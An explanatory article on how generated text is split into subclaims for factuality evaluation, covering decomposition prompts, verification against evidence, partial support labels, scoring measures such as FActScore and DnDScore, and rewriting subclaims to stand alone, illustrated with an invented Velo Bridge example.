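# Splitting Generated Text into Subclaims to Measure Factuality, and Labeling Partial Support

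## Why are generated texts checked one subclaim at a time?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs. Factuality evaluation measures how much of such an answer is true, or how much of it a chosen source supports. Most evaluators now split the answer into short statements, find evidence for each one, check each against its evidence and combine the verdicts into a score. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) calls this "decompose-then-verify" approach the dominant paradigm for long texts.

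In this field, a claim is a statement, usually a sentence, that someone can check against evidence. A subclaim is a smaller statement that an evaluator takes from a claim and checks separately. Many papers call it an "atomic fact" or "atomic claim". The word "fact" is misleading because many atomic facts turn out to be false.

### What a single verdict hides

Long answers mix good information with bad, often within one sentence. For *FACTSCORE* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues asked three commercial systems for short biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split the biographies into pieces of information and checked each against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences and 34.7 pieces of information, or 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, Wikipedia supported only some of the pieces.

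A single verdict on a text like that has to be either strict or lenient. If every piece must have support, almost any biography of this length fails. Min and colleagues give an example of two answers, one with 66.7% of its pieces supported and the other with 10%. Both score zero under the strict rule. A third label for mixed texts would not separate them either, because both are mixed.

The unit also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5 in 2025, gives error rates by claim and by response. The older model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, a little under three times the 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, more than four and a half times the 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. Both comparisons are fair, since one measures how often a claim is wrong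 and the other how often a reader meets a serious mistake. However, counting a whole response as a failure ignores the correct claims in it, and o3's responses contained 7.7 correct claims on average. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which documents an August update to ChatGPT's models, still reports both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one, as judged by a language model with web access.

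In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) say that checking subclaims also lets an evaluator give partial credit, point to the part of a sentence that departs from the source, and more easily find the passage that bears on each part. These benefits depend on splitting the text well, which does not always happen. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *ElementCheck* that splitting can cut sentences too finely or change their meaning, and that a fixed procedure wastes effort on easy sentences. Their system checks structurally simple sentences whole and splits only the complex ones.

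### Split, find evidence, check, combine

An invented example will serve throughout. Neither the bridge nor the engineer exists. Suppose that a model writes:

> Ana Ruiz, a Spanish engineer, designed the Velo Bridge, which opened in 1932 after two years of delay.

Suppose also that the only evidence at hand is this:

> The Velo Bridge opened in May 1932. Its designer was the engineer Ana Ruiz.

The first step is decomposition, which means splitting the claim into subclaims. The example claim splits into five. The second step is to find evidence, the passages an evaluator checks a claim or subclaim against. The answer may cite these passages, a user may supply them, or a search engine may retrieve them. In the example, they are already given.

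In the third step, a model called the verifier decides whether the evidence supports the subclaim. In some studies human annotators do this instead, but Min and colleagues paid them about $4 per biography, and this cost is the main reason for using a model. The verifier checks for entailment. For a 2009 evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined a text as entailing a statement if a person who reads the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof. It also runs in one direction only. "The bridge opened in May 1932" entails "the bridge opened in 1932", but the second sentence does not entail the first.

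| Subclaim | Relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz designed the Velo Bridge. | "Its designer was the engineer Ana Ruiz." | Supported |
| Ana Ruiz is an engineer. | "Its designer was the engineer Ana Ruiz." | Supported |
| Ana Ruiz is Spanish. | None | Not supported |
| The Velo Bridge opened in 1932. | "The Velo Bridge opened in May 1932." | Supported |
| The Velo Bridge opened after two years of delay. | None | Not supported |

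Even the first row takes some reading, since "its" refers to the bridge only in light of the sentence before.

The fourth step combines the verdicts. The evidence supports three of the five subclaims, so the sentence's factual precision, or share of supported subclaims, is 60%. An evaluator who wants a label for the whole sentence could instead call it partially supported, since the evidence supports only some of it.

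The evidence neither supports nor contradicts the two remaining subclaims. If the passage had added that the bridge opened on schedule, it would have contradicted the subclaim about the delay. Schemes with only two labels mark both missing evidence and contradiction as "not supported", so a reader of the final score cannot tell them apart.

### Support is not truth

Whether a subclaim is supported always depends on the particular evidence it is checked against. Ruiz may well be Spanish, and a biography that describes her that way would support the subclaim, but the two-sentence passage still would not.

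A real case comes from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article never mentioned the year of the election. The BBC's own one-sentence summary placed the election in 2016, and so did a summary by a language model. The year was correct. It was also, by the rules of the study, a hallucination, because the article did not contain it. (The article did mention that the sitting mayor would step down "next year", so a reader who knew the date of publication could have worked it out. Whether the date counts as evidence is a decision for whoever designs the test.)

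True additions like these are common in human writing. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators compare summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. In 76.9% of the summaries by journalists, all three annotators marked at least one word as lacking support. Judged by support alone, the best of the four models did slightly better, at 73.1%.

The annotators next used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the models' unsupported summaries were true. They did not check the journalists' summaries, which the researchers presumed to be accurate. Of the best model's summaries, 26.9% stayed within the article, and another 7.8% went beyond it but were judged true by all three annotators. Maynez and colleagues reported that over 90% of that model's hallucinations were erroneous. So a lack of support was a strong sign of error in a 2020 summarizer's output, but presumably a weak one in a BBC journalist's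 work. The strength of that sign depends on who wrote the text and how complete the source is.

When a very complete source omits a claim, the omission can be evidence against it. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported statements from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web. In 23.3% of them, the problem was that Wikipedia did not mention something it should have mentioned if it were true. One such statement listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but her page and the film's page don't mention each other, which is decent evidence against the statement. Another said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which his page also omits. That omission looks like much weaker evidence, since an encyclopedia could easily leave out such donations.

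A statement can also be supported by a source and still be false. PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a first-time director, and a sentence in Wikipedia supported this. However, a table in Wikipedia listed only one award, and the sentence's source, a news article, did not back it up. A verifier that retrieved only the sentence would have correctly labeled the statement as supported, even though it was false.

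Some researchers therefore test whether a source supports a statement, rather than whether the statement is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) ask whether an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. For example, a passage might give George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. A listener would accept that, according to this passage, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, even though the number 25 doesn't appear in it. Rashkin and colleagues leave the trustworthiness of P to separate measurements. Min and colleagues' score similarly measures support in a source that the user trusts, rather than agreement with a single global truth.

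The word "hallucination" is used on both sides of this divide. In its broad sense, it means content that a model presents as fact but that is false or lacks support in the chosen evidence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, through summarization to its everyday use for any factual error. The paper gives an example in which these senses conflict. A model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might call it correct.

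Their remedy is to specify a reference for every test, whether a document, a database or the world at large, and to label each claim true, false or unknown against it. Only false claims count as hallucinations. With the two-sentence passage as the reference, the sentence about the Velo Bridge therefore contains two unknown claims and no hallucinations, while the broad definition counts both claims as hallucinations. Both counts are valid, but a hallucination rate means little to a reader who does not know which definition was used.

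### Where the method came from

Evaluators were checking texts in small units before chatbots existed. In the early 2000s, the Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluations for summarization software, had judges compare each summary with a reference summary written by a person. For every unit of the reference summary, the judge estimated whether the other summary expressed 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its meaning. Judges found it hard to be consistent, and when they repeated the task, they agreed with their own earlier answers only 82% of the time.

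*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the pyramid method, which replaces the percentage with a count. Annotators read several human summaries of the same news and mark the content that recurs, in units no bigger than a clause. One unit from four sentences about the Lockerbie bombing is that two Libyans were officially accused, which appears in all four. Another is that the indictment was in 1991, which appears in three. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. The score measures whether a summary picked the important content, not whether the content is true. But the units proved useful for checking too. In its 2009 evaluation, NIST took statements from such units and had systems search ten news documents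 for every sentence that entailed them.

The labels come from fact-checking research. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them, such as by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators then labeled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", without seeing the sentence it came from. Wang and colleagues (2026) still use these three labels.

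Thorne and colleagues told annotators that the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" does not refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. Annotators were to label the claim "not enough info". By the same rule, a passage that called Ana Ruiz a French engineer would not refute the subclaim that she is Spanish.

FEVER also came with a simple program that retrieved documents, selected sentences from them and tested for entailment, covering the two middle steps of today's pipeline. It chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to find the right evidence for claims that were supported or refuted. Many of its correct labels were therefore based on evidence that could not justify them. The program had no splitting step and little need for one, because annotators were told to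 put a single piece of information in each claim.

*Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) uses claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, whose six ratings include "half-true". The paper argues that a program that outputs only "half-true" is of little use, because readers can't tell which part of the claim is true. Its dataset, ClaimDecomp, splits 1,200 claims into 6,555 yes-or-no questions, with two annotators per claim. Some questions are literal, meaning they come straight from the claim's wording, and others are implied. For example, one Facebook post said that Nancy Pelosi put $1.25 million into Tesla shares one day before Joe Biden ordered the whole federal fleet to go electric. An implied question is whether the purchase was improper insider trading, which the post insinuates without stating. Chen and colleagues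 trained a language model on the dataset, and it recovered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones.

Checking subclaims one at a time can miss the questions a claim only implies. Another of the claims, by Biden, compared statistics that were each correct but came from different periods. The comparison was misleading, and the claim was rated "half-true". A pipeline that checked each statistic separately would have found no error.

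In 2023, Min and colleagues combined these lines of work and applied them to text written by a model. Their atomic facts resemble the pyramid method's content units, and their check against Wikipedia follows the fact-checking literature. They had a language model, InstructGPT, split the text first, and then had people revise its output.

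## How is a text split into subclaims?

Most splitters are language models that follow a prompt. Researchers vary the instructions, the example splits, and how much the model is trained for the task. These choices affect the final score because they determine how many subclaims a text yields and what each one contains.

### Prompts with example splits

The simplest method is to show a language model a few finished splits and have it continue the pattern. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WICE*, call their version Claim-Split. They used it to build a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and the web articles those sentences cite. With the Velo Bridge claim as input, their prompt would look like this:

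```
Segment the following sentence into individual facts:

Sentence: [first example]
Facts:
- [subclaim]
- [subclaim]

[five more examples in the same format]

Sentence: Ana Ruiz, a Spanish engineer, designed the Velo Bridge,
which opened in 1932 after two years of delay.
Facts:
```

The prompt contains no definition of a fact, so the model has only the six examples to go by in deciding how finely to split. The model was GPT-3.5, and the sentences in the finished dataset have three subclaims on average. (Kamoi and colleagues left out sentences that yielded only one subclaim or more than six.)

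Min and colleagues had annotators revise InstructGPT's splits. The annotators merged subclaims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%, so they found them too small more often than too large. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia names three TV shows and ended up as eight subclaims: that she has appeared in TV shows, that she appeared in each of the three, that each of the three is a TV show, and what the initials of one of them stand for. Their automated score uses InstructGPT's splits without revision.

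Later prompts have more rules. The one in *FactReasoner* (2025) has eleven, including an instruction to leave factual errors uncorrected. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) explains why, using a false claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter changes it to the true statement that Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949, the verifier marks the subclaim as supported and the score doesn't count the error. The shorter prompt in *MaxIM* (2026) requires one fact per sentence, nouns instead of pronouns so that each subclaim can stand alone, and no omissions.

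Liu and colleagues first have the model pick out the parts of the text that a fact-checker could in principle verify. The model then writes simple facts as triplets, each made up of two things and the relation between them, and adds further details as labeled qualifiers. In the bridge example, the relation "designed" would link Ana Ruiz to the Velo Bridge.

### What makes a good split

Researchers use different names for the tests of a good split, but three recur:

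- **Completeness**, or coverage: the subclaims together contain all the information in the claim.
- **Correctness**, also called coherence or faithfulness: the claim backs every subclaim, so splitting has added or changed nothing. This is separate from truth. A correct split of a false claim contains at least one false subclaim.
- **Atomicity**: each subclaim carries only one piece of information.

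The five-part split of the Velo Bridge claim in the previous section does well on all three. A bad split might be:

1. Ana Ruiz, a Spanish engineer, designed the Velo Bridge.
2. The Velo Bridge opened in 1932.
3. The Velo Bridge took two years to build.

| Test | Good split | Bad split |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All five pieces of information appear. | The delay is missing. |
| Correctness | The claim backs every subclaim. | The two years of delay have become two years of construction. |
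| Atomicity | Each subclaim adds one piece of information. | The first subclaim combines her role, profession and nationality. |

The same text, checked against the same evidence, can get different scores depending on how it is split. The good split scored 60% against the earlier two-sentence passage. The bad split would score 33%, since the passage fully supports only its second subclaim. A different bad split that left out Ruiz's nationality and the delay would score 100%.

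Splitting a text into atomic subclaims has no obvious stopping point. The good split's subclaim about the delay could be divided again into "the opening was late" and "the delay lasted two years." Whether that is an improvement depends on what information is lost.

### What people found when they checked splits

Kamoi and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check Claim-Split's output for 700 Wikipedia sentences. The workers found that 97.7% of the subclaims were correct. Omission was the main problem, since the subclaims left out information from 7.7% of the sentences, while another 0.9% of the sentences had an incorrect subclaim but nothing missing. The workers did not check whether subclaims could be split further. Wanner and colleagues point out that the workers' instructions included a subclaim that could be split further and told them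 to ignore this.

Kamoi and colleagues then sorted 30 of the mistakes by type. A third fitted no category, and some fitted more than one.

| Type of mistake | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Missing clause in the middle | 16.7% |
| Missing details | 13.3% |
| Over-splitting | 13.3% |
| Missing first clause | 10.0% |
| Misread sentence structure | 10.0% |
| Missing parentheses | 6.7% |
| Missing item joined by "and" | 6.7% |

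Some omissions are harmless, as when one split left out the full name of a research center, which the sentence gave in parentheses after the initials. But an omission can also turn a true sentence into a false subclaim. One sentence said that until Kim Clijsters and Justine Henin rose to the top of women's tennis, no Belgian except Dominique Van Roost had ever ranked in the top ten. The split dropped the opening clause, which made the subclaim false because Clijsters and Henin both later reached the top ten.

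Kamoi and colleagues expected that better examples in the prompt would stop the model from leaving out clauses and parentheses. They saw no easy fix for cases where one phrase is needed in two subclaims. For example, one sentence described a man named Howard who lived in London with his wife Cerys, a doctor. The model used "his wife Cerys" in the subclaim that Cerys is a doctor, but didn't write a subclaim that Howard lives with her.

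Over-splitting is also hard to fix. According to another sentence, Elisabeth Murdoch, a former executive at the broadcaster BSkyB, set up the production company Shine Limited "after she quit as broadcaster". The model wrote separate subclaims about her setting up the company and her quitting. Neither contains "after", so the order of events is lost. A source in which Murdoch founded Shine before leaving BSkyB would support both subclaims but contradict the sentence. Kamoi and colleagues suggest keeping the two events together in one subclaim, which is less atomic but more complete. Similarly, if a splitter reduced the end of the Velo Bridge claim to "The Velo Bridge opened" and "There was a delay of two years", nothing would connect the delay to the opening.

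More recent checks have found fewer omissions. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 subclaims from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer, and three subclaims were missing. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, checked how 120 passages were split and found problems in 11. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three did not split far enough, two left a reference such as a pronoun unresolved, and one contained an uninformative subclaim. None of the 120 omitted anything. Correcting the 11 by hand changed those passages' scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

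Both checks are small, and the researchers were judging their own pipelines. They also used different texts from the 2023 audit, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Still, omission, the most common failure in 2023, almost never occurs in these samples.

### Splits guided by grammar and logic

A splitter can also start from a sentence's grammatical structure. Wanner and colleagues tested a program called PredPatt, which takes a grammatical parse (a map of which words depend on which) and extracts each verb or other predicate with the words attached to it. The results are often fragments, so a language model rewrites them as sentences. This worked poorly. For example, the phrase "civil rights" produced the subclaim "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". In a second method, the researchers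 gave the parse to a language model and had it split the sentence.

Their own method takes its idea of a fact from philosophy. For Bertrand Russell, an atomic fact is a property of one thing or a relation between things. Wanner and colleagues combined this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that treats events as things too. A birth, for example, is an event with a person, a place and a year. In simplified notation, "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" becomes:

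birth(e) ∧ person(e, Song) ∧ place(e, Gongju) ∧ place(e, South Korea) ∧ year(e, 1967)

Here, e is the event and ∧ means "and". The sentence splits into five subclaims: Song was born, his birth was in Gongju, his birth was in South Korea, his birth was in 1967, and Gongju is in South Korea.

Wanner and colleagues took the 21 example sentences from Min and colleagues' prompts, split them again by hand based on this notation, and put the new splits, but not the notation itself, in the prompt. One of the hand-made splits contains an error, with the film *Parasite* dated to 2019 in the sentence but 2009 in the subclaim.

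### How far the score moves

Wanner and colleagues tested how much the splitting method matters by changing only the method. They used each one to split 500 biographies from each of 12 language models, then computed factual precision with Min and colleagues' automated procedure. They also gave each method a DecompScore, the average number of subclaims per biography that a language model judges to be supported by the original sentence. Invented subclaims don't raise this score, and leaving out claims or combining several into one lowers it.

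| Splitting method | Subclaims per biography | Backed by the original sentence | DecompScore | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with logic-based examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| Prompt to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 97.2% | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| Prompt from Min and colleagues | 32.6 | 97.2% | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt, reworded by a model | 33.2 | 86.0% | 29.2 | 24.1% |
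| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| Claim-Split prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 20.0 | 33.0% |

Factual precision for the same biographies ranges from 24.1% to 35.3%, depending on the splitting method. Most of that range comes from PredPatt, whose subclaims often distort the text. The other five methods fall within 2.3 points of each other, even though one produces more than twice as many subclaims as another. The differences can be larger for a single model's biographies. GPT-4's score 51.1% with the logic-based examples and 56.1% with the prompt to split as much as possible. ChatGPT scores slightly higher than GPT-4 with PredPatt, but GPT-4 comes first with every other method.

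The examples in a prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. Two of the prompts, with different instructions but the same examples, split the sentence about Nash identically. The number of examples made little difference. Min and colleagues' prompt yielded 1.3 more subclaims per biography with one fixed example instead of seven.

The Nash sentence also shows how one error can make several subclaims fail. It states that he earned bachelor's and master's degrees in mathematics from the Carnegie Institute of Technology in 1948. Min and colleagues' prompt produced a series of subclaims that repeat the degrees and add first the institution, then its present name, then the year. If a source supported everything except that the master's degree was in mathematics, five of the nine subclaims would fail, for a score of 44%. In the researchers' own hand-made split, one of twelve would fail, for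 a score of 92%.

Wanner and colleagues consider the method with the highest DecompScore the most trustworthy, although the texts get lower factuality scores with it than with most of the others. This method, a prompt with logic-based examples, still misses some subclaims. Wanner and colleagues split a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into 15 subclaims by hand, while the prompt produced eight and omitted that his legacy was "rich".

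They also recommend discarding any subclaim that the original sentence does not support, so that claims added by the splitter do not count against the text. With Min and colleagues' prompt, this raised average factual precision from 35.3% to 38.0%. However, discarding subclaims does not recover claims that the splitter left out.

A high DecompScore can also be misleading. The over-split sentence about Shine Limited would gain a point for separating two events that belong together. Huang also objects that a model could get a very high score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same supported subclaim.

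### Scoring a split automatically

DecMetrics, Huang's alternative, uses three scores. Completeness is the probability, according to an entailment model, that the subclaims taken together support the original claim. Correctness is the share of subclaims that the claim supports. The third score, semantic entropy, is meant to reward splits with many distinct subclaims. It puts two subclaims in the same cluster if either entails the other, and then computes

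−Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of subclaims in cluster C. The five subclaims of the good Velo Bridge split form five clusters, which gives log 5, or about 1.61. If a model added "Ana Ruiz was the designer of the Velo Bridge", there would be six subclaims but still five clusters, and the entropy would fall to about 1.56. The same paraphrase would raise a count of supported subclaims from five to six. A model that returned the claim unsplit would do well on completeness and correctness but get zero for entropy.

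None of these scores is enough on its own. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama 3.2 3B had by far the highest entropy, 2.62, but only 10.8% of its subclaims were correct, because it produced many different statements that the claims did not contain.

Another approach is to compare a model's subclaims with ones written by people. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, did this for 635 sentences from answers about videos. They matched each model subclaim to the human subclaim with the greatest word overlap and averaged the overlap scores to get precision. They then matched each human subclaim to a model subclaim in the same way to get recall, and combined the two into an F1 score. The best setup, which scored 81.8, used Gemini 3 Pro to take one sentence at a time and rewrite it to stand alone before splitting it. Splitting a whole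 answer at once lowered the score to 80.1, and rewriting and splitting in a single step lowered it to 78.8.

F1 here measures how many words a model's subclaims share with the human ones, so a score of 81.8 does not mean that about 82% of the subclaims were right. If the human subclaim is "The Velo Bridge opened in 1932", a model that writes 1933 matches five of the six words and gets 83%. "Ana Ruiz was the designer of the Velo Bridge" gets only 67% against "Ana Ruiz designed the Velo Bridge", although the two mean the same thing. The measure is better suited to comparing setups than to estimating how many splits are good.

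Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, address the problem with paraphrases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Their scores were 15 to 32 points higher than with a word-overlap measure, but part of that gain may reflect a more generous scale. In one of their examples, subclaims about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize have a similarity of 0.41, though they are about different events.

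Tran and colleagues also test atomicity with grammar rules. Their program flags a subclaim if it joins two clauses that each have their own subject, contains an adverbial clause, or contains a relative clause with its own subject. Splitting flagged subclaims at those points reduced the share of flagged subclaims by 47% to 100%, depending on the model and the dataset. But because the rules only detect clauses, they would not flag "Ana Ruiz, a Spanish engineer, designed the Velo Bridge", which contains three pieces of information. They would flag the combined subclaim that Kamoi and colleagues recommended for Shine Limited, because "after she quit as broadcaster" is an adverbial clause, and splitting it there would bring back the original mistake.

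Another check measures the share of the sentence's names, dates and numbers that appear in at least one subclaim. This would catch many omissions, but not the bad split of the Velo Bridge claim, which keeps both names, the year and the "two years" while changing what the two years refer to.

### Models trained to split

A program that scores splits can also help train a splitter. Huang first trained small language models on example splits, then used reinforcement learning to reward outputs with higher DecMetrics scores. The smallest model has 80 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It got 98.9% of its subclaims correct, compared with 94.8% for Qwen3-32B, a general model 400 times its size. Qwen3-32B was more complete, at 95.7% against 91.4%. However, the test was fairly easy, since its claims averaged only 1.5 subclaims each. It is weak evidence of how well the models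 would split sentences like the one about the Velo Bridge, which has five.

*DecomposeRL* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that splits claims into questions. Its seven training rewards include ones for covering the claim, varying the questions, and asking only necessary questions. Another language model assigns five of these rewards, so the splitter may learn to overlook whatever that model overlooks.

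In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) had a very large model write example splits for about 15,000 sentences, then trained a much smaller model on most of them. The smaller model first decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable and rewrites that part to stand alone. It then lists the relations that the split must preserve, such as cause, time or attribution, before writing the subclaims. Listing the relations is meant to prevent losses like that of "after" in the Shine Limited sentence. After this training, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct formatting, for meeting a checklist of quality criteria, and for subclaims that lead the verifier to the right verdict on the sentence.

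Across six test settings, ranging from single sentences to whole answers, this model wrote an average of 8.1 subclaims per input. An untrained model of the same size wrote 22.9 when given Min and colleagues' prompt, which Magomere and colleagues describe as over-splitting. DyDecomp, an earlier system that learned from the verifier's confidence when to split, produced 1.7, which they describe as under-splitting. On single sentences by ChatGPT, the untrained model wrote about 11 subclaims with the prompt, while Min and colleagues counted 4.4 after human revision. A prompt that worked reasonably well with one model may therefore split far too finely with another.

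Researchers also disagree about what a splitter should aim for. Wanner and colleagues favor the method that gets the most supported subclaims out of a text. Magomere and colleagues want subclaims of whatever size the verifier handles best, so by their standard the right way to split a sentence can change with the verifier.

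## How much context must a subclaim keep?

Splitting can produce a subclaim that nobody can check on its own. Suppose a splitter turns part of the Velo Bridge claim into "It opened in 1932." The subclaim doesn't identify the bridge, so a verifier given only that subclaim might search and find a page about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, which did open in 1932. The verifier could then mark the subclaim as supported, even if the Velo Bridge had opened in 1950.

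Writing out the name usually solves this, but not when two people or things share a name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If a splitter replaces "she" with "Ann Jansson", a page about an athlete of the same name could still seem to support this false statement about the footballer.

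Each added detail, however, is one more thing that can be wrong or missing from the evidence. "The Velo Bridge, designed by the Spanish engineer Ana Ruiz, opened in 1932" leaves little doubt about which bridge is meant, but the two-sentence passage used earlier doesn't include Ruiz's nationality. A strict verifier would therefore reject the whole statement, even though the passage supports the year. Her nationality would also count against the text twice, because it is already a separate subclaim.

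Sometimes the added detail is false. In an example from *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), a language model rewrote the subclaim "He began his wrestling career", about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, to say that Guerrera was also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui, which is a different wrestler's name. The verifier accepted the original subclaim and rejected the rewritten one.

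### Rewriting a subclaim to stand alone

Decontextualization means rewriting a subclaim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. Wanner and colleagues list four kinds of edit, which they take from a 2021 framework by Choi and colleagues. Suppose that the answer about the Velo Bridge continued, "However, it closed to cars after the flood." The edits would be:

1. Replace pronouns and complete partial names: "However, the Velo Bridge closed to cars after the flood."
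2. Remove words that only link the sentence to the previous one: "The Velo Bridge closed to cars after the flood."
3. Add a phrase that pins down a reference: "The Velo Bridge closed to cars after the flood of 1951."
4. Add background: "The Velo Bridge, a road bridge, closed to cars after the flood of 1951."

The last two edits add information, usually from elsewhere in the answer. That information may also be false, because the evaluator is testing the same answer.

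It also matters whether the splitting or the rewriting comes first. In an example from Wanner and colleagues, a biography wrongly gives Quentin Tarantino's year of birth as 1902 and calls him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The same sentence gets three very different scores:

| Procedure | What happens | Supported subclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | Only one subclaim mentions the 1930s. | 2 of 3 |
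| Split, then rewrite | Every subclaim now mentions the 1930s. | 0 of 3 |
| Rewrite, then split | "American filmmaker" becomes an extra subclaim. | 3 of 4 |

In the last case, the extra subclaim is also among the previous sentence's subclaims, so the text gets credit for the same fact more than once.

### Adding as little as possible

Gunjal and Durrett propose two criteria for a good rewrite of a subclaim. It must mean on its own what the original meant in context (decontextuality), and it should add as little as possible (minimality). They call a statement that meets both criteria a "molecular fact", since a fully atomic one may have too little context to interpret.

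They define minimality by the evidence that could support a statement. If M is the set of rewrites that meet the first criterion, the best one is

argmax |E(m)|, for m in M,

where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m. For example, a writer could identify a man named Jason Martin as a rugby player or as a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys. Both are specific enough, but more documents will mention that he plays rugby, so "rugby player" is the better choice.

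Nobody can count all those documents, so the method relies on two prompts. In the first, a language model names the subject of the subclaim and considers whether it knows of others with the same name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession or year of birth. In the second, the model takes a detail of that type from the answer and adds it to the subclaim. One example in the prompts is "He is best known for hosting CBS News Sunday Morning." The model should recognize that Charles Osgood could be a broadcaster or a psychologist, and write "Charles Osgood, the commentator, is best known for hosting CBS News Sunday Morning."

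Gunjal and Durrett first measured how often simpler rewriting methods add too much context. They rewrote 812 subclaims from ChatGPT's answers using two prompts, a basic one of their own and one from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system. They looked for rewrites that added a second fact, as when the rewrite of "The album was released in 2018" also called the album a compilation. For each of these, a language model wrote an article that supported the other facts in the answer but left out the added one. An automatic verifier then flagged cases where the article supported the original subclaim but not the rewrite.

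The verifier flagged 13.4% of the claims with the basic prompt and 3.9% with SAFE's, but many of the additions were necessary. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "In the US", even though the addition makes the claim harder to support. After reading the flagged cases, the researchers judged that 9.6% and 1.7% of all the claims had gained too much context. The articles were written to omit the added fact, so these figures measure how often a rewrite could cause an error, and there would be fewer errors with real evidence.

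The second experiment tested for too little context. It used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's Wikipedia page. The researchers also checked 25 rewrites per method by hand.

| Method | Average words | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims | Good rewrites | Added too much | Still ambiguous |
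|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Basic prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% | 24% | 24% |

All three rewriting methods did better than no rewriting. The molecular method produced the most good rewrites and did best on unsupported claims, but the basic prompt had the highest overall accuracy. The last three columns are rough estimates because they are based on only 25 rewrites per method. Even with the best method, most unsupported claims got the wrong verdict, although these biographies were chosen to be confusing.

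The hardest claims were in places where a biography switched from one person to another with the same name. In a test with GPT-3.5, the two simpler methods did worse on these claims than no rewriting. A rewriter that takes details from earlier sentences will attach the first person's profession to a fact about the second.

Others have adopted parts of this work. Huang uses the basic prompt to clean up subclaims after splitting, and *From Articles to Premises* (2026) applies minimality to evidence, rewriting sentences from fact-checking articles for reuse. Liu and colleagues use a check that allows a subclaim to be vague where the source is vague. For example, a subclaim that mentions "other conferences" fails only if the source names them.

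### Checking a subclaim together with its context

Wanner and colleagues' scoring method, DnDScore, keeps the short subclaim and gives the verifier the rewritten version as context. A single prompt, called DnD, produces both versions of each subclaim. For the Velo Bridge, the verifier would get a reference document and the context "The Velo Bridge, designed by the Spanish engineer Ana Ruiz, opened in 1932", then check whether "It opened in 1932" is true. It would use the context to identify the bridge but check only the year.

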